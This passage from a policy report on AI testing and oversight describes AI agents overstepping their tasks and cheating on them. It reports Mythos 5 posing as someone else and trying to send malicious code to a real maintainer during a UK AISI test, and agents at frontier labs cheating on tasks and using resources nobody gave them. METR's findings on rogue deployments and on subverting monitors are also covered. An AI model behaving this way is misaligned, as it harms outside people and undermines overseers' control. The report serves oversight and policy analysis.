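AISI promised tighter control over internet access, monitoring that could block an agent during a test, and checks that each task had a permitted solution. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a news site's summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that AISI has also committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. AISI had resumed testing new models by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had examined beforehand. On 1 October AISI published an update on its security changes and the work that remained.

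AISI also began checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour that it might have missed. Even a large search can miss incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, after which the company disclosed three incidents on 30 July. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found those transcripts in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR.

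### Two investigations of one model

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. They worked separately but shared findings as they went. They agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group would see versions without the sensitive details. AISI also gave METR the transcripts and access it needed for its own review. These are among the few terms of access AISI has made public, and AISI and Anthropic negotiated them after the incident, for this investigation.

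When an agent runs out of room for its working history during a long task, it replaces the history with a summary and carries on. Järviniemi and colleagues, who carried out AISI's study, took the history up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and had the model summarise it. They then edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation.

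The researchers also asked the model about the situation directly. After about four edits, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it kept attacking, and even after 16 edits it did so in every sample. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

To see whether the problem went beyond Mythos 5, AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task:

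| Model | Developer | Runs in which it attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models look far better than Mythos 5 here, but the comparison is unfair because they considered much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. AISI could not say how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

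Anthropic also replayed the original transcript. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started early in the transcript. That fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might hurt real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when the transcript made clear that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggested a kind of "momentum" as the explanation. AISI's results fit that idea, because its replays began when the model was already about to attack. Both studies simulated the outside world's replies, so neither can show exactly what the model would have done on the real internet.

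Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never before seen one of its models try to manipulate real people in this way. In mitigation, it said that the agent had tried permitted methods first and that AISI's faulty instructions had made it nearly impossible to succeed by those methods. It added that the safeguards on Fable 5, a model it sells to the public, would have flagged the attack at once. That is reassuring about customers' use of the model, but less so about tests and other work where the safeguards are off.

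AISI suspects that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. Its invalid arguments always supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. AISI thinks training that rewards completing tasks may be responsible, but it could not confirm this without information about how Anthropic had trained the model. Voluntary access let AISI establish in detail what Mythos 5 did, but did not give it that training information, which would be the best evidence of why the model did it.

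### The models that did not arrive

In June 2026, before the dispute with AISI, the US government imposed temporary export restrictions on two American models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both. It had lifted the restrictions by the time AISI ran its tests in late July.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a limited group of approved partners, without first giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The *Financial Times*, which broke the story, reported that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Publicly, a government spokesperson said that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before.

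Anthropic's announcement said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. Later that month, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the models at issue in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, which made the reason for the limits on Mythos 5.1 clearer.

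Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to be sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, while Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model.

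The evidence suggests that Anthropic was not retaliating when it withheld Mythos 5.1 four weeks after AISI published an embarrassing account of Mythos 5. The White House request is a simpler explanation, and Anthropic later shared transcripts and findings with AISI for the October studies. The White House policy does not explain everything, since AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release at around the same time. American testers may already have finished with Astra, or the two companies may have understood the policy differently.

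On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its position and would again let American developers give AISI early access. Reuters' version of the story, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), said that representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to requests for comment, so the *Telegraph*'s report was at first the only source for the reversal.

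AISI's later publications suggest that its access returned after weeks rather than months. Its study of 23 October includes Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, with their hacking filters off and their full chain of thought visible, which is more than an ordinary customer gets. Its December work on monitoring used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November. But Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna were on the market before AISI's access returned, so its tests could not prompt changes to those models before release.

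### Whether to make testing compulsory

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. In November of that year Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations and make AISI more independent of ministers. Two years later the UK still has no such law.

The government has since defended the voluntary system. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave evidence to Parliament on 8 July 2026, before the incident at AISI and the dispute with Washington. According to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), he said that AISI already received recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, but that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach.

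This was a reasonable argument in July. If developers hand over their models willingly, a law adds little, and it might give them reason to provide only what it requires. AISI now also gets extras such as models with reduced safeguards and joint investigations. Parliament would also have to keep the requirements up to date. eWEEK points out that any law would need to settle whether testing covers only the model or also the agent built on it, with its tools, passwords and network access. The July incident arose from that wider set-up, and testing only the model's answers to questions would probably not have revealed it.

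By the end of September the minister's factual claim was no longer true, because AISI had missed pre-release testing of models from two of the three companies he named. Supporters of a law can reasonably say that a system is unreliable if it can be suspended at a foreign government's request.

It is less clear that a British law would have kept developers providing their models for testing. The obvious way to enforce one would be to ban the sale of untested models in Britain. That would have had no effect on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering there. It might have worked for Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models, but Anthropic and OpenAI could have delayed their British release until the White House was satisfied. And if the US government had used export controls, as it did in June, the companies would have had to break American law to obey the British one. A legal duty would work best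 against a developer that simply preferred not to cooperate, which does not seem to be what happened in September.

Compulsory testing would not necessarily let AISI disclose more. When a public body can compel companies to provide information, British law often restricts what it may reveal. The Enterprise Act 2002, for example, limits what the Competition and Markets Authority may disclose about the businesses it investigates, and the Freedom of Information Act absolutely exempts anything that another law forbids a public body to release. If Parliament gave AISI the power to demand models and added a similar restriction, AISI would have more access but less freedom to disclose what it found, unless the law made an exception for incidents.

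## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: testing under government secrecy

CAISI gets access to American models on much the same voluntary basis as AISI, but the public learns far less about what it finds. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations. The framework under which developers can submit their most capable models for federal review is also secret, and federal law makes it a crime for the centre's staff to reveal a company's secrets without authority.

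### The agreements with five developers

The centre made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Both companies promised it access to their major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, MeriTalk reported, it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

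According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" give the centre models with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can join the evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that works on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where only people with security clearance can work.

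By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that the public still could not use. That total includes tests done after release, and it does not show how long each test took or how much the testers could see. But federal staff were examining internal models that few other outsiders had seen. If one of those models had caused an incident, they would have been among the few people outside the company with a chance of noticing. Their chances would not have been very good, because the announcement covers testing, research and information-sharing but does not mention activity logs or interviews with employees.

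Later in May the Department of Commerce took the details of the three new agreements off its website. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the department gave no explanation. NIST's list of the centre's news now has nothing between a report on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, dated 1 May, and an assessment of another Chinese model released in June. The removal took away one of the few official statements of what the developers had agreed to, but it did not cancel the agreements, and nothing suggests that the testing stopped.

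Before May 2026, the public knew little about the terms of the testing agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. The May 2026 announcement still does not specify what the centre must keep confidential, whether a developer can object to a report, or what a tester should do on discovering an incident.

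### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second way for the government to examine models and put the security agencies in charge of it. The Federal Register published the order three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the system. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, while CISA defends civilian ones. The three had to consult the Department of Commerce through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, although Commerce had described it a month earlier as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

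The three bodies had to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" to measure how well models can hack. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached it, after consulting CISA and White House officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company might never see the full results for its own model.

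Developers can then join a voluntary framework. They can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access to it for "up to 30 days" before sharing it with "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could allow only two and still comply with the order's wording. The period also ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before public release. By comparison, Charnock and colleagues call for at least 20 working days (about four weeks) in their taxonomy, even for minor updates.

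The order attaches conditions to this access, including "appropriate confidentiality", "nondisclosure requirements", and terms on security, intellectual property and "use". These terms must mainly bind the government, since it receives the model. The word "use" suggests limits on what officials may do with a model as well as on what they may say about it. The order does not define "appropriate" and makes no exception for incidents. A developer could therefore ask for a nondisclosure agreement that covers everything a tester learns, and the order gives officials no reason to refuse.

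The system is also limited to hacking. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or one that had deceived its developer's staff, unless the model was also good at hacking. CAISI's own agreements are broader and, as far as outsiders can tell, remain in place.

Nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under that section, a developer could release a model even if the NSA concluded that it was extremely dangerous. But the government has other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed its export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled access to both models, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). After that, developers had good reason to consider what might happen if they didn't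 volunteer their next model.

The Congressional Research Service identified several weaknesses in the arrangement. A major developer might decline to take part, the government might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the danger. Companies that do take part may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming results. The answers would be useful to anyone trying to learn about an incident, but also to a foreign spy, and storing them together in federal systems makes those systems a more attractive target.

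### The halt to publication

A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. The *Journal* linked the pause to growing concern about national security. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much of the work the public should see.

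That explanation is weak. The order requires a classified process for measuring hacking ability, but it does not tell CAISI to stop publishing, and much of the centre's work has nothing to do with hacking. A short pause in publishing would make sense while officials decided what to classify. But they had until 1 August to complete the new system, and after that date the need to implement the order no longer explained much.

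Members of both parties objected. In a letter to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser on 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's public reports had exposed security flaws in Chinese models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He agreed that the NSA's expertise was crucial and that adversaries might steal American technology, but asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

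Budd also read the order to mean that the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The text is ambiguous because it provides for sharing "as appropriate" and then assigns "such a determination" to the director, a phrase that more naturally refers to determining whether a model is covered. If Budd is right, an intelligence chief controls even what the tested company learns about the results.

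Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked for the specific justifications for removing the documents about CAISI's testing agreements and for blocking its reports, and requested answers by 1 September.

Khanna also asked about the centre's leaders. The White House had removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, although Khanna described him in one question as ousted too. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took charge temporarily. In November, according to ABC News, the centre still had no permanent head, and two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

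Some critics fear that this arrangement will let political staff soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others expect it to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but the centre would report bad news about American companies less reliably if its superiors were also trying to promote those companies abroad.

#### What the centre has published since

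ABC News also reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", but this is too broad. NIST's list shows that it has gone on publishing, though with a clear pattern in what it covers:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| June or later | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese model, released 16 June |
| July | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI | Chinese model |
| August or later | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Chinese model, released 14 August |
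| October | Practices for handling incidents, with the NSA and CISA | Guidance |
| November | Draft guidance on measuring uplift | Methods |

Since June, every evaluation of a specific model has been of a Chinese one. The centre assessed GLM-5.2 after the reported order to stop, so either the order never applied to Chinese models or officials relaxed it within weeks. The reports on Chinese models may also have become less complete. Khanna complained that the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in these models, although the administration's own AI plan required it to study both.

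One possible explanation is that Z.ai, the maker of the two GLM models, lets anyone download their weights, so CAISI can test them without an agreement and has no promise of confidentiality to keep. Another is that American commercial interests benefit from reports on the flaws of Chinese models but not from reports on the flaws of American ones.

The centre has published results about an American developer's model before. An older entry on NIST's list is a joint pre-deployment evaluation with its British counterpart, from when both were called AI safety institutes. Publication was therefore possible under voluntary agreements, at least with the developer's cooperation. The list contains far fewer than 40 evaluation reports, so most of the evaluations the centre counted in May have never appeared there.

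Outsiders can still learn how the centre thinks models should be tested, but not how any recent American model performed. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about how to measure the help a model gives people. On 28 October, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of models' knowledge of chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a tool to help government agencies judge the risk from a model.

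### The unpublished framework

An official said in early August that the government had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline and was discussing the next steps with others, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not release the document, the testing measures or the date when companies would begin. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

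Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over the use of government power, had requested it on 7 August under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The group sued in early September to enforce the request (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In its complaint, the group called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

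The first batch of records came quickly. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described 132 pages that officials had redacted almost completely. The pages confirmed little more than the names of two White House technology officials who had taken part in the discussions.

On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the identity of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which companies could join GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had asked developers in September to withhold new models from AISI, replied for itself and three other bodies. They had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them, even in part.

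The reply did include an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. The entries include a seven-page Word document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and a draft executive order from May. The refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

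The government relied on three of FOIA's exemptions to withhold the framework:

- **Exemption 1** covers properly classified information about national defence or foreign policy.
- **Exemption 3** covers information that another statute protects. A law of 1959, for instance, protects information about the NSA's activities whether or not it is classified.
- **Exemption 5** covers privileged documents inside government, including advice and drafts that officials exchange before they reach a decision.

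The last of these looks weak for a finished framework. Courts have long held that an agency cannot use the privilege for internal deliberation to hide a policy it has adopted, and the government may also lose the exemption for a document it has shared with companies. The other two are harder to overcome because judges usually defer to officials on national security. Exemption 3 also makes the NSA's role more important, because moving testing from NIST to the NSA may move the records from an agency that routinely publishes to one with a special law against disclosure.

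The government withheld the framework without citing the exemption for companies' confidential information, so the secrecy covers the government's own rules rather than a developer's designs. Without those rules, outsiders cannot tell whether testers may report an incident, to whom, or whether the developer has a say in the decision.

### What federal staff may disclose

CAISI's staff would face legal limits even if the White House withdrew its order. Some apply to the agency when it answers a request, and others apply to each employee personally.

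The main restriction on individual employees is the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law that covers nearly all federal officials. It forbids them to reveal certain business information they learned through their work, including trade secrets and details of a company's processes, operations and "style of work", unless a law authorises the disclosure. An employee who breaks the law loses their job and faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both.

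Prosecutions are rare, but a cautious employee may stay quiet even without expecting one. Unlike the British law on breach of confidence, the Act has no general exception for disclosures in the public interest, so a tester's own judgement that the public ought to know is not enough. A statute or a properly made regulation can authorise disclosure, as the Supreme Court explained in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979).

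Disclosing classified information carries heavier risks, including ten years in prison for some unauthorised disclosures. A tester who had seen an incident during classified work would have to establish which parts were secret before reporting it, and might not be able to ask anyone outside the secure system.

When a journalist requests a CAISI report, the agency also has to consider FOIA's Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. Until 2019, an agency generally had to show that disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court removed that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Information now counts as confidential if the company normally keeps it private, at least where the government has promised to do the same. Almost everything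 a frontier developer gives CAISI would qualify.

The process also favors the developer. Before releasing information that a company has marked as confidential, an agency normally tells the company and lets it object. If the agency decides to release the information anyway, the company can ask a court to stop it. The requester may wait months, unable to see the document that the developer, the agency and perhaps a judge are discussing.

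Two limits on Exemption 4 could matter for incidents. First, the exemption covers only information the government obtained from someone else, so it does not automatically cover measurements CAISI made itself. It can still cover parts of a report that would reveal what the developer supplied. Second, the federal appeals court in Washington held in 2023 that information is not "commercial" merely because its release would have commercial consequences. A description of how a developer trains its model is plainly commercial, but the fact that a model broke out of its test environment may not be, even if the news would hurt the company's share price.

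The first limit resembles the British rule, but American law has a way around it. A federal laboratory can work with a company under a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. The CRADA statute forbids the laboratory to disclose confidential business information it gets from the company. It also lets the laboratory protect results of the joint research from disclosure, including under FOIA, for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the company supplied them.

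If CAISI tests models under CRADAs, it could therefore keep its own findings secret, much as it can a developer's. NIST lists a CRADA between the centre and OpenMined, a nonprofit. The May 2026 announcement calls the arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI "agreements", so it is unclear whether the five-year protection applies to them. The laboratory "may" give that protection but does not have to, so a developer that wanted it would have reason to write it into the contract.

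CAISI can still publish under these laws. It can report its own measurements, leave out a developer's secrets, or ask the developer to agree to disclosure. Its earlier pre-deployment report shows that this can work. But officials must approve publication, and since June they have been reluctant to do so.

### The case for secrecy

The administration has serious reasons to keep some of this work secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. The tests may reveal weaknesses the NSA knows about in American systems, or in foreign systems it wants to enter. If developers knew the exact questions, they could train a model to score just below the threshold, even unintentionally.

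Secrecy may also improve testers' access. A developer that trusts the government to keep quiet can hand over a model without safeguards, explain its design and admit it is worried about a result, but would be more careful if it expected a public report. Officials also see a security risk. In June, the Commerce Department was concerned that Chinese or Russian intelligence services might use Anthropic's models. After an incident such as the theft of a model's weights, an early, confidential warning to the NSA could do more good than a press release.

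These arguments justify withholding test questions, attack methods and unfixed weaknesses. They are much less convincing as reasons to hide the framework's general rules, the number of models reviewed or the fact that an incident occurred. AISI has named American models that attacked real people during its tests and described what they did, while leaving out sensitive details.

CAISI's own reports on Chinese models are further evidence that it could publish some findings about American ones. With AISI, it announced that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting offensive cyber operations. Officials evidently thought they could publish this conclusion without giving attackers instructions. They could answer that the report gave little away, because American models are more capable and anyone can test a model whose weights are freely available. That would be a reason to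 publish less about American models, but it doesn't explain why CAISI publishes nothing about them.

### Who would hear about an incident

If a CAISI tester learned that a developer's internal model had copied itself to an unmonitored server, the tester could tell the centre's director, and experts from other agencies who joined the evaluation might already know. The NSA and the White House could learn of it within hours. CAISI could not fine the developer or halt its work, but another part of government might use export controls, as the Commerce Department did in June.

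In this sense the centre could already be a reporting channel, because an authority would learn of the incident without waiting for the developer's report. But the public would depend on officials deciding to publish, and a FOIA request would probably fail unless the requester already knew roughly what had happened.

Congress is in a better position, since FOIA's exemptions do not entitle an agency to withhold information from it. A committee can demand records and subpoena them if necessary. But Budd wrote as an individual senator and Khanna as the leader of his committee's minority, so neither could compel an answer alone. Even a committee would need some reason to ask about a particular company, and it could not freely repeat a classified reply.

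State regulators have even less leverage. A few states now have reporting laws for developers, but these do not require federal testers to share their findings. A state could receive a reassuring account from a developer while federal officials held evidence that contradicted it.

Guidance from October may widen this gap. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, so it is meant for outside evaluators as well as developers. Three concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly. The agencies also want organisations to prepare for near misses.

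Their definition of a "control incident" includes significant actions that break the operator's rules even if they affect nobody outside the company, so it would cover the model on the unmonitored server. But the agent must have acted without instructions from its operator or an attacker. The definition would exclude an employee using an internal model to break into a rival's network, or a thief copying the weights by hand.

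If developers follow the guidance, the government will hear about more incidents than it does now. Whether anyone else hears about them will depend on what developers choose to disclose publicly, because the agencies receiving the notices have not promised to publish them.

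## Assessing the whole company: METR's reviews of internal AI use

AISI and CAISI mostly study models. But whether a model can do damage inside the company that built it also depends on which passwords the company lets its agents use, who watches what they do, and how quickly staff could shut them down. Suppose two developers have the same model. One lets its agents do anything an engineer can do and rarely checks on them, while the other confines them and reviews everything. A test of the model would give the same result at both companies, even though the first is in far more danger.

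A detective asks whether a suspect had the means, motive and opportunity to commit a crime. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that covers AI risk, argues in the video *Landmark new METR report* (2026) that tests of a model miss opportunity altogether, because a model's opportunity to do harm depends on how secure the company's systems are.

Pre-deployment evaluation also depends on a planned release. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months without planning to release it, so no release date prompts anyone to test it. A company-wide assessment can run on a regular schedule and cover whatever the company is using at the time.

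### Four companies in four weeks

METR carried out the first assessment of this kind with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and the results came out in May in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR calls it a pilot. The work went in this order:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought.
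2. Each company supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its AI was improving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company, drawing on this information and its own tests.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote one public report on all four and sent them a draft a week before publication.

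METR mainly asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

When the agents could easily check their own progress, they finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). One benchmark required them to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the source code. METR also gave them eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight.

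The agents were far worse at strategy and stealth. METR gave Anthropic's best internal models 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for subverting the company's monitoring, and the models did about as well as chance at telling them apart. 80,000 Hours also describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and made nothing in any of four runs.

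METR found that agents cheated to finish hard tasks, or to look as if they had. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, the same model was told to use GPT-3.5, an older AI model, but the account it was given had no credit left. It noted that only the output would be scored, searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. An agent that behaves like this has a reason to take computing power nobody gave it, because that would help it finish its task. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

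As for opportunity, engineers often gave an agent all of their own permissions and let it act without asking first. Access to a model's weights was harder to get at Anthropic and OpenAI, where two people had to approve it. Google DeepMind planned to introduce a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of no such protection at Meta. The companies' monitoring had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour, though its quality varied. In a separate exercise, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile agent.

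METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

METR was confident partly because it thought that monitors reading the chain of thought were likely to work, since the companies' best models could not carry out long reasoning without writing it down. That reason may already be weakening. AISI's maths test of GPT-6 Astra showed that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, though still far less than the days of planning that a serious rogue deployment would take.

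### The 44 cases of misbehaviour

In its plans for 2026, METR (2025) had included tracking unintended behaviour by models over time. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a list of cases in which an agent did something clearly against its user's intention, 44 of them so far. METR uses "incident" broadly here, since an agent that cheats in a test endangers nobody. But METR also states where the cases came from, which gives a rough idea of how much a company-wide assessment brings to light:

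| Where METR learned of the case | Cases |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models the companies had shared | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Private disclosure by a participating company | 2 |

Only two of the 44 cases became known because a company told METR about them in confidence. Another 18 came from METR's tests. They show how the models behave, but they were not events that had already happened at the companies. METR chose them as the most interesting from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Of the other 26 cases, 24 were already public.

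The companies shared two unpublished cases, and they may have had few others worth mentioning, or plenty. METR cannot rule out "much more severe incidents" that companies did not report or did not catch. The public cases give some reason to suspect that companies kept others to themselves. All but three came from Anthropic, the other three came from OpenAI, and none came from Google or Meta. This probably reflects differences in what the companies publish more than differences in how their models behave, because METR saw agents cheat so routinely that it would be surprising if Google's and Meta's had behaved well throughout. METR used an AI agent to search public documents, so it may also have missed some cases.

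METR also kept the two private cases anonymous, so a regulator who read about them would not know which company to ask.

In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR reasons that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That is encouraging for these cases, but an agent that had successfully hidden its actions would probably not have been included.

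The severity scores also warrant some caution. METR sorted the cases into four tiers by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. It then had Claude Opus 4.7 score the cases within each tier, although seven of the cases came from Opus 4.7's own system card.

### Reviewing Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of the risks from its models. METR has reviewed several of them, each time checking whether the evidence supports the company's claims.

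METR began these reviews in October 2025 with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and it gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR thought this came much closer to the scrutiny it hoped for, but warned that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

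In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text. It assessed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later version, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

METR's (2026) review of 8 May was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

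An outside reader would have had trouble finding that mistake. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that Anthropic had published only a summary of the survey, and that its case also relied on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. METR had obtained some of this evidence through other work with the company.

METR's review found an error and weak reasoning in Anthropic's original report. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report.

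#### A safeguard failure that Anthropic disclosed itself

In August Anthropic published a new risk report and revealed that for 11 months the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered its contractors' conversations with its models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The gap affected 133 million exchanges, and Anthropic downgraded the verdict it had given in February.

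METR's reviews that spring probably would not have found this, because they covered sabotage and automated research. An evaluator can have the full text of one section of a report and still not know about a failure that belongs in another section. The public learned of the gap because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains much that the company had no obligation to reveal, and even covers an unreleased model, identified only as "Model 2". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) came away with a somewhat better opinion of the company, assuming it was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

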